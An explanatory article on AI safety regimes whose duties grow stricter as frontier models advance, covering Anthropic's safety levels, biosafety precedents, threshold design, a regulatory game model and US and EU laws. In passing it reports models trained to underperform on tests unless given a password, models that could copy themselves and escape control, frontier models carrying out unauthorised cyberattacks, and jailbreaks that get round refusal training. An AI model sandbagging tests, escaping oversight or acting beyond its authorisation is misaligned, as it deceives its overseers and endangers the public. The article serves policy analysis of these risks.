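# Safety requirements that grow stricter with each generation of frontier AI models

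## What it means for safety requirements to accumulate

Some laws, bills and company policies require developers of the most capable AI models to do more for safety as those models advance. These requirements are cumulative when each step, or *level*, keeps the duties of the one below and adds new ones. A company whose model could do little harm might only have to test it and publish the results. If a later model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would still have to test and publish, and would also have to guard the model against theft and block dangerous requests. The fact that moves a model up to a level, such as a test result or the amount of computation used to train it, is that level's *trigger*.

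### Frontier models, and when a duty can apply

These regimes deal with *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model is trained on very broad data and can then draft a contract, debug software or answer chemistry questions without having been built for any of those jobs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* threaten public safety on a large scale. It uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first to let a non-expert make a chemical weapon, and it advises regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art model might. As a rough first filter, it suggests training compute and mentions 10^26 arithmetic operations, which perhaps no model had reached at the time. In practice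 the two definitions cover much the same models. Both exclude a program that only searches for toxic molecules, however dangerous its output, because it does one job.

A frontier developer first trains the model on that broad data (pre-training) and then adjusts its behaviour with further training. This produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Staff may use the model inside the company before customers get it. A law can impose a duty at any of these points.

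Developers can apply safety requirements just before release, when they have a finished model to test, but for some risks that is too late. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can take a model before its release. Leaked weights also spread fast. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. A model might also do damage while only employees are using it. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, therefore separated "deployment" risks, which come from people using a model, from "containment" risks, which come from merely possessing one. Whether training may continue depends on the containment measures.

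Developers can also have safety duties after they release a model. Users later discovered, for example, that telling a language model to reason step by step improved its performance on many problems. A developer that had tested the model without this instruction would have underestimated its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learn something like this.

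The drawback of acting early is that, before training, the developer has no model to test and has to forecast what it will be able to do. Still, proposals have been moving toward earlier assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it.

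A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some safeguards protect the weights. The company gives few employees access to them and watches for insiders who might copy them. Other safeguards limit what users can get from the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use a second model, a classifier, to catch dangerous prompts and answers. All of these safeguards can fail, and people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the training. Testing a model or publishing a report on it isn't a safeguard in this sense, because the model is just as dangerous afterwards. Regimes usually require testing anyway, because without it nobody would know which safeguards to demand.

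### Three meanings of "cumulative"

Duties that add up from level to level, the meaning given in the opening paragraph, matter most for what follows. Anthropic stated this meaning in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under its table of "AI safety levels" (ASLs): "All safety measures are cumulative above the previous level."

ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and carries no requirements. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. This meant the company had to secure the weights against opportunistic attackers, publish a "model card" describing what the model can and can't do, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test for warning signs of the next level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and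 keep running without human help. Security then had to be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, experts also had to attack the model in search of catastrophic uses (red-teaming). All the ASL-2 requirements, including the model card and refusal training, still applied.

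Accumulation could also mean that each new model must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This requirement concerns results, so a developer can add duties at every level and still fail it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in a thousand dangerous requests gets past a model's safeguards, and one in two thousand gets past its successor's. The successor looks safer per request, but if its answers are good enough to get a weapon built and the old model's were not, the public is in more danger than before. Comparing the safety of two models therefore requires a measure of harm as well as a failure rate. One of Amodei's proposals comes close to this requirement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei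 proposed no values for the thresholds, which an expert agency would set.

A model can still move down a level when each level adds duties. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if the world's defences improved, for example against biological or cyber attacks, or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. The existence of other companies' equally dangerous language models would not count, since each developer could then point to its rivals and the whole industry could relax its safeguards together.

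Finally, a company can accumulate requirements from several jurisdictions at once. A Californian developer with European customers answers to the state, the federal government and the EU, and each may require its own paperwork. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework written for California's law and the scaling policy that it treats as the real one. Amodei nonetheless wants federal law to set a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and thezvi agrees. The alternative is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

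Two other meanings of accumulation can change what level-by-level duties cost or achieve. The first is overlap between jurisdictions. If five states each defined the same level differently, a developer would pay for five sets of tests and filings, probably without making its model any safer, and would have a better reason to leave. The second is an increase in duties compared with the previous model, which does little good if the danger grows faster than the duties.

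### Where the idea came from

Microbiologists had a ladder of this kind decades before AI companies did. The standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, goes back to 1984, and the editors of an earlier edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* traced its format to an older booklet that sorted disease agents by hazard. There are four biosafety levels (BSLs), and ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, from the US government's public health preparedness agency, sets out what each one adds:

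- At BSL-1, researchers work on an open bench in lab coats and gloves, and there must be a sink.
- BSL-2 adds restricted access while work is going on, and a safety cabinet for any procedure that could infect someone.
- BSL-3 adds medical surveillance of the staff, air that flows only from clean areas towards contaminated ones, and an entrance through two interlocking doors.
- BSL-4 adds a separate building or sealed-off zone, full-body suits with their own air supply (or fully enclosed cabinets), and a shower on the way out.

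A researcher in an air-supplied suit still follows the basic practices of BSL-1. The lead scientist and the institution's biosafety staff and committees set the level for each piece of work through a risk assessment. They consider how the agent causes disease, how much of it is needed to do so, what the researchers plan to do with it, and whether there is a vaccine or treatment. The CDC manual is advisory. Its editors write that they did not intend it as regulation, though they recognise that some people use it that way.

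Anthropic said it had modelled its levels "loosely" on the biosafety levels. As it acknowledged, the main difference is that the pathogens requiring BSL-4 exist and have been studied, while nobody has built the AI systems that would require the highest safety levels. Biologists also generally know what is in a vial before they open it, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do by training and then testing it. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which every new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

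In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the case for making such rules binding. They proposed that the result of a risk assessment should determine whether a developer may release a model and with what safeguards, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. This principle underlies numbered safety levels, though the paper did not propose any. They also expected frontier models to need stricter standards than most other AI, such as risk assessments before training and the avoidance of large jumps in capability between model generations. They doubted that companies would do enough on their own, and discussed giving a public authority the power to punish non-compliance, or to license the release and perhaps the development of frontier models.

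Companies still acted first. The research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as a policy in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR called this a first step and expected voluntary commitments to fall short.

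Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. The policy did not define the upper safety levels, because Anthropic thought definitions written in advance would almost certainly not last. Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it first trained an ASL-4 model, and so on, which it described as "building the airplane while flying it". This approach was probably unavoidable given how little anyone knew about future models, and Anthropic was candid about it. But it meant that the company would write each new set of requirements shortly before having to meet them, while it had a commercial interest in what they required.

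In May 2024 the idea spread to the rest of the industry when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. They agreed to publish *safety frameworks*, policies stating the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and what they would do to stay below them. In the extreme case, they pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Governments were more tentative, and 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds without yet setting any, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies signed the commitments later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier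 AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and Anthropic has revised its own policy more than once.

### Two questions

The matter is more urgent in late 2026 than it was in Seoul. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and that a September accord between AI companies and President Trump remains voluntary. It also reports that the Democratic majority entering Congress next year wants firmer rules, though lawmakers have not agreed on preemption. Amodei is asking for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some of his critics think slowing down is not enough and want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

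Cumulative requirements can work only if someone can tell when a model has reached the next level and the developer has the stricter safeguards ready by then, including some that may not have been invented when the rule was written. They could also lead companies to move their headquarters, training runs or product releases to places with looser rules, and governments that want the industry might weaken their own rules to attract it.

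## How such a regime is designed

The drafters of such a regime must choose a trigger, write the duties for each level, decide when those duties apply and who checks them, give someone the power to stop a model, and arrange for the levels to change later. These choices limit one another. For example, if a duty applies before training, its trigger must be something the developer can know by then, which rules out the model's test results.

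### Choosing the trigger

The simplest trigger for stricter requirements is a new *generation*. Whenever a developer replaces its most capable model, the replacement must move up a level. A *compute threshold* is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a *capability threshold* on what the model can do in tests, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

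Any criterion for which AI systems a requirement covers can err in two ways. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule under-inclusive if it misses systems that pose significant risks, and over-inclusive if it covers systems that don't. Nobody can draw the line exactly, so the more cautious a legislature is, the more over-inclusion it will accept to avoid missing risky systems. Developers also need to be able to tell whether a duty applies to them before they have to comply with it.

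The choice of trigger can change which models face stricter duties. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases models A, B and C, in that order. Depending on its trigger, the law applies stricter duties to a model that counts as a new generation, that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, or that scores at least 60 on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. B took less compute to train than A because the developer had found a better training method.

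| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Test score | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| New-generation trigger | caught | caught, unless the developer calls it an update | caught |
| Compute threshold (10^26) | caught | missed | caught |
| Capability threshold (60) | missed | caught | caught |

The compute threshold misses B, the first model that gives dangerous help, and puts stricter duties on A, which doesn't need them.

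Models like B are realistic. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), while Mistral-7B, from late 2023, did better on a standard test with 7 billion. Parameters are only a rough guide to compute, but a fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. The proposal still sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would let the regulator include models that fall slightly below it or have an unusual design. B might be included if its developer told the regulator about the new method.

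Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend compute as an initial filter and capability as the main trigger for extra safeguards. In the example, though, a filter at 10^26 FLOP would exclude B before anyone tested it. The filter has to be low enough for efficient models to reach the tests, perhaps at the 10^25 FLOP that the EU's AI Act uses, but developers will then have to test many harmless models too.

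A worse problem with the new-generation trigger is that the developer could avoid the stricter duties by releasing the same model B as "A.1", a minor update. What to call a model is partly a marketing decision. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of its historical cases is Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck and so face easier environmental rules. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its original provider. To avoid them, the company might steer the system with prompts instead of retraining it and argue that it had changed nothing substantial.

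A law could define a generation by the size of the improvement rather than by the model's name. A developer could then split a large improvement into small ones. Five successive updates of 10 per cent each compound to 61 per cent, but none of them looks like a new generation. To prevent this, the law would have to require that each model be compared with the last one that went through a full assessment. Since that comparison measures capability, the new-generation trigger would become a kind of capability threshold.

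Developers can game the other two triggers as well. They can stay under a compute threshold by using a large model to train a small one that performs nearly as well (distillation), or by spreading training over so many devices that the total compute is hard to measure. Yew and colleagues suggest that developers might stay under a capability threshold by reporting only the tests on which the model does badly, or by training it to underperform. Researchers have already trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude whose performance on a chosen test depended on whether the prompt contained a password. Yew and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during tests. Of the three triggers, only the capability threshold depends on how dangerous the model is, so it is probably the best basis for the strictest duties, as long as the tests can be trusted.

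### The safety margin

A model can cross even a well-chosen capability threshold unnoticed if nobody tests it in time. The usual remedy is a *safety margin*, which means setting the threshold below the point where a model would be dangerous without stricter safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for such a "safety buffer" in the definition of each new safety level. *Certified Safe* instead puts the margin in the safeguards, which would have to work for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects.

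If capability doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, it can grow between two tests by a factor of

2^(t/d).

If capability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, a model that scores just under the threshold at one test could be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable by the next. To be safe, the threshold would have to be about 35 per cent of the dangerous level. Testing every three months would reduce the factor to about 1.7, and the threshold could rise to about 59 per cent.

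Testing and installing safeguards take time too. If the developer needs one month to run the tests and two more to install the safeguards, nine months pass between a clean result and the new safeguards working. The factor is then 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, and the threshold has to fall to 21 per cent of the dangerous level. A regulator might therefore gain more from having safeguards ready in advance than from testing more often.

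The formula assumes that the doubling time is steady and known. If the true figure were three months instead of four, capability would grow fourfold between six-monthly tests. The formula also assumes that capability is measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful. The length of task that a model can complete meets this condition, but a score out of 100 doesn't, because a model that scores 65 can't double its score. The tests must also bring out everything the model can do. Finally, the formula assumes that growth is smooth, which is disputed. *Certified Safe* treats sudden, unpredictable jumps in ability as a significant risk, while Schuett and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether such jumps are real.

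Developers can test a model at *checkpoints*, the intermediate versions saved during training, instead of on fixed dates. *Certified Safe* would require the developer to predict the model's performance at each checkpoint, with a margin of error, before training starts. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer must revise its later predictions. It could run cheap tests very often and the full set less often. Testing at checkpoints shortens the interval between tests when capability is growing fastest, and comparing the results with the predictions shows the regulator how well the developer understands its model. The developer also has an incentive to predict accurately, because predicting too much capability means paying for unnecessary safeguards and predicting too little risks a pause in training.

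### Older models and late rivals

The thresholds in the example are *absolute*, so a threshold score of 60 stays at 60 whatever other companies build. A *frontier-relative* threshold moves with the best model available. Many definitions of frontier AI are relative in this way. Koessler and colleagues point out that an early UK government definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that a later version dropped "today's", so the frontier rises as models improve.

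The choice between a relative and an absolute threshold matters most for models behind the frontier. Suppose the stricter duties cover any model within 10 points of the best one. When model C arrives with a score of 80, model B, at 65, is no longer covered, although it gives exactly the same help with biological weapons as before. A rival that reaches 65 a year later never faces the duties. Some developers might find it profitable to stay just far enough behind the leader to avoid them. Under an absolute threshold of 60, B stays covered, and the rival's model is covered as soon as it reaches that score.

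Relative thresholds still have some advantages. The most capable model has abilities nobody has seen before, so it makes sense to examine it most closely. A relative threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small. *Certified Safe* warns that better training methods could carry many companies past a fixed threshold and leave the regulator with more applications than it can handle. The same ability may also become less dangerous as defences improve, though defences are unlikely to improve exactly as fast as frontier models.

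A relative threshold suits the duty to look for unknown dangers, which is most urgent for the newest models. An absolute threshold suits safeguards against a known danger, because a working recipe for a pathogen is as harmful from the tenth company as from the first. Companies that reach an absolute threshold later would have to pay for the full safeguards, which may be hard for a small company, but they could probably copy some of the methods the leaders had to invent.

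Designers must also decide whether a new level applies to models that customers already use. Exempting them is called *grandfathering*. The argument for it is that the developer followed the rules of the time and can't retroactively do a risk assessment before training or take back any weights it has published. The argument against it is that being older doesn't make an exempt model less dangerous. If a new level came into force between B and C, C would have strong protections against misuse and B wouldn't, so anyone looking for help with a weapon would use B. Developers would also have a reason to rush models out before the deadline.

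A reasonable compromise is to apply new duties to models already released only if the developer can still carry them out. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add monitoring, filters and better protection for the weights after release, and a law could require this within a few months. The model would be exempt only from duties that belong to an earlier stage of development. If that exemption ends when the developer changes the model significantly, though, the developer has a reason to call every change minor.

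### The duties at each level

Schuett and colleagues list the main duties that legislators could impose on frontier developers:

- assessing risks, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities
- taking safety and security measures, such as defences against hackers and monitoring for misuse
- keeping risk below set thresholds
- letting outsiders such as auditors examine the systems
- disclosing information about models, safety measures and incidents
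- setting up internal risk management, such as a risk committee of the board

Outside audits, like the strongest security, might start only at a higher level.

Legislators then have to decide how precisely to write each duty. They could set a principle, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", or a rule that prescribes a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose. Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles, under close supervision from regulators and outside parties, and add rules as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that developers' incentives differ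 from the public interest. If supervision turned out to be weak, principles would leave companies to decide for themselves what counts as safe, and more rules would be the better choice.

To decide how strong the safeguards at a given level should be, Koessler and colleagues suggest starting from a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear rules, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Analysts can work backwards from such a limit through the steps that lead from a model to the harm, and find the capability at which the risk becomes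 too high and the safeguards that would bring it back within the limit.

As a made-up example, suppose society accepts that one model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that 50 groups a year would try to use the model for this, and that a model with a test score of 60 raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. Together, the groups would add about a 1-in-2,000 chance per year, five times the limit. A score of 60 is therefore past the capability threshold, and the safeguards would have to stop at least 80 per cent of the groups. If 500 groups tried, the safeguards would have to stop at least 98 per cent.

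The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows the real number of groups or how much a given model helps them. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they warn that a hard limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it, and they see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Even when the estimates are poor, setting a risk threshold forces someone to say in public how much risk is acceptable, a judgement that a capability threshold alone leaves hidden.

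### Which company has to comply

Companies often build products on another company's model, as when a start-up adapts a general-purpose model to screen patients. The law can put a safety duty on the model's creator, on the company that adapts it, or on both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats this choice as a game and finds that a weak requirement on the adapting company alone can make the product less safe than no requirement.

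The players are a regulator, a company that creates a technology (the creator) and a company that adapts it (the specialist). The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the creator brings the technology to a safety level b₀, and the specialist then raises it to a final level b₁. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

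In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality and customers pay for it, so revenue is r × b₁. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. If the creator's share of the revenue is s, then:

Creator's profit = s·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − s)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. With r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and the revenue split equally, the formulas give these results:

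| Floor | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on creator | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 on creator, 1.00 on specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

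Without a floor, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Requiring the specialist to bring it to at least 0.49 lowers the result to 0.49, because the creator can then add no safety and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it continues to participate. The creator loses its half of 0.01 in revenue but saves its entire safety cost. Without the floor, the creator wouldn't benefit from adding no safety, because the specialist would add only 0.25 on its own and the creator's profit would fall to 0.125.

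The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with an equal revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the product's safety to the level of that floor, so the loss can approach a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some floor lowers safety. When the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the floor of 0.49 again lowers safety to 0.49. The creator then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, and the specialist makes zero profit.

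Raising the floor to 0.50 or more removes the danger, provided the companies still build the product, because the final level can't then be lower than without regulation. But the creator still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist. Binding both companies works much better: with floors of 0.50 and 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. They would have liked to agree on this themselves, but neither could rely on the other. Once the creator had added 0.50, the specialist would make the most money by adding only 0.25. The law makes the promise enforceable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

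Weak floors aimed mostly at the specialist also backfired in simulations of 49,686 games in which companies choose performance as well as safety. However, the model has no rival creators or cheating, and its customers pay for safety, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have bought the product, so its numbers can't be used to predict what real companies will do. The mechanism is still plausible, and it counts against laws that regulate only the uses of AI. Most cumulative regimes bind the frontier developer, which is the creator in this game. If they also put duties on downstream companies, they should keep the developer's floor high enough that it can't leave safety work to its customers.

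### When duties fall due, and who can stop a model

*Certified Safe* describes in detail how duties could apply from the first plans for a model until after its release. It takes as its pattern the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and imagines a similar agency for AI. The process has five phases, and a developer can enter the next phase only with the agency's approval:

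1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much compute it expects to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
2. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model's design and data, the training schedule, the predicted capabilities, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres.
3. During training, the agency inspects the work and compares the test results with the predictions. Meanwhile the two sides draw up the list of requirements for release and plan an experiment for each one.
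4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a document that states how the developer may deploy it.
5. After release, the developer must keep up the safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

Drawing up the requirements during training saves time, since training lasts several months anyway. For large projects, a board of agency officials and independent experts decides at each step, so it's clear who can stop a model and when, but much less clear on what grounds. The FAA can write a list of requirements because engineers have learned why planes crash from decades of accidents. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a comparable list for AI, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets it.

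A lighter regime could let developers go ahead unless the regulator objects. The regulator would then have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas under an approval regime the developer must show that it is safe enough. Doubt about a model's safety would therefore no longer delay its release. Time limits also matter. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. But the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to turn a drug down, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after a second disaster. An AI law with a deadline should say what happens if the regulator misses it.

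Schuett and colleagues distinguish these advance checks from later penalties, such as fines, liability for damage, or taking a system off the market. They expect regulators to need a mix of the two. *Certified Safe* argues that an agency with the power to recall a product in effect has the power to approve it, since no company would release a product that the agency was about to recall. That may be true of a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, but if someone has published or stolen a model's weights, a recall order won't delete the copies. In those cases, regulators need the power to stop a model before release, and sometimes before training.

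Someone also has to verify the developer's claims. A company could report false test results, use a model internally without permission, or deploy a different model from the one the agency approved. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and better ways to track large amounts of computing. Yew and colleagues suggest that independent parties should carry out risk assessments under the EU's AI Act, which lets companies do much of the assessment themselves. Outside auditors would bring expertise that regulators lack, but they have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. The regulator should therefore at least be able to reject an auditor.

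### Revising the levels

Some of the levels will be wrong at first and will need to be changed. A legislature has the most authority to change them, but it may need years. An agency can act faster if the law allows it to adjust thresholds and duties. The company can act fastest, but it also has the most to gain from a weaker rule. One solution is for the legislature to set the purpose of each level and how much risk it tolerates, while the agency updates the compute figures and the tests. A regime can also start with fewer requirements. *Certified Safe* suggests that a first version might require approval only before release, with approval before training added once models become more attractive to thieves.

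Revision matters more for cumulative requirements than for ordinary rules, because a mistake at the lowest level carries over to every level above it. A test that was useful when the law passed may become worthless a few years later because every new model gets full marks. If nobody can remove it, the developers of the most dangerous models will still have to run it and file the results. The agency that revises the levels therefore needs the power to delete duties as well as add them, but developers will ask it to delete useful ones too. To make useful duties harder to remove, the law could require the agency, before dropping any duty, to publish its reasons and some evidence that the risk won't rise.

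## How far laws and bills tighten as models advance

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly impose fixed duties. Anyone who trains a large enough model has a few duties, and the biggest companies have more. Neither set grows if a company's next model is far more dangerous than its last. The company must still follow its own safety framework, which may require stricter safeguards. European rules limit what such a framework can contain, and some proposals in Washington would go further.

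| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Main duties | What changes when a model is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act adopted in 2024; signing the code is voluntary | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of smaller ones that the EU designates | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Under the code, the developer's own risk tiers call for more safeguards |
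| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on releases and incidents | Whatever the company's framework provides |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Whatever the company's framework provides |
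| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Mainly large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Whatever the company's framework provides |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Framework, audit and, in the top tier, a licensed assessor | The assessor can find the safeguards inadequate |
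| Senator Cantwell's framework | Principles without bill text | Frontier developers | Federal standards, government and outside testing, audits | More review and oversight |

### Levels based on company size

California's law has been the pattern for the other states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon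 of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A company with annual revenue above $500 million keeps all the duties of a smaller one. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, include its risk assessments in each release report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. A company reaches this higher level by increasing its revenue, regardless of what its models can do. A start-up that raised $20 billion from investors and trained the world's most capable model, but sold nothing, would not have to write a framework unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue.

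New York's final law requires the same frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office at the regulator can also make rules. New York may therefore be able to tighten some requirements without passing another law.

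Illinois has the same 72-hour limit, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). It will also require large developers to hire independent auditors, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a state AI law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

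State laws have been getting stricter from one to the next, though none of them gets stricter as models advance. The trend is fragile. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that legislators put mandatory outside checks into both the California and New York bills and then removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the newer state bills that CSIS examined leave out that requirement.

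The compute threshold makes it hard to tell which companies the state laws cover. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that only three models had passed 10^26 FLOP by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's duties apply but the states' don't. The count of three is probably too low. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for California's law although none of its models is among the three, and outsiders have to estimate a model's compute when its developer doesn't publish it.

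California's legislators knew that the threshold would become outdated. They wrote into the law that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself. Under an earlier draft, the attorney general would have proposed ways to deal with the companies that make such models, and the legislature would again have made the decision.

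Penalties for breaking the state laws are small for this industry. New York's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that a company needs to count as a large developer. Delaying a model's release by a few weeks could easily cost more. California and Illinois also have civil penalties. The House bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for 100 days could owe $100 million.

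### The EU's tiers

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four duties, which CSIS lists as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. The details of how to carry them out are mostly in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, comes closer than any American statute to requiring more as models advance.

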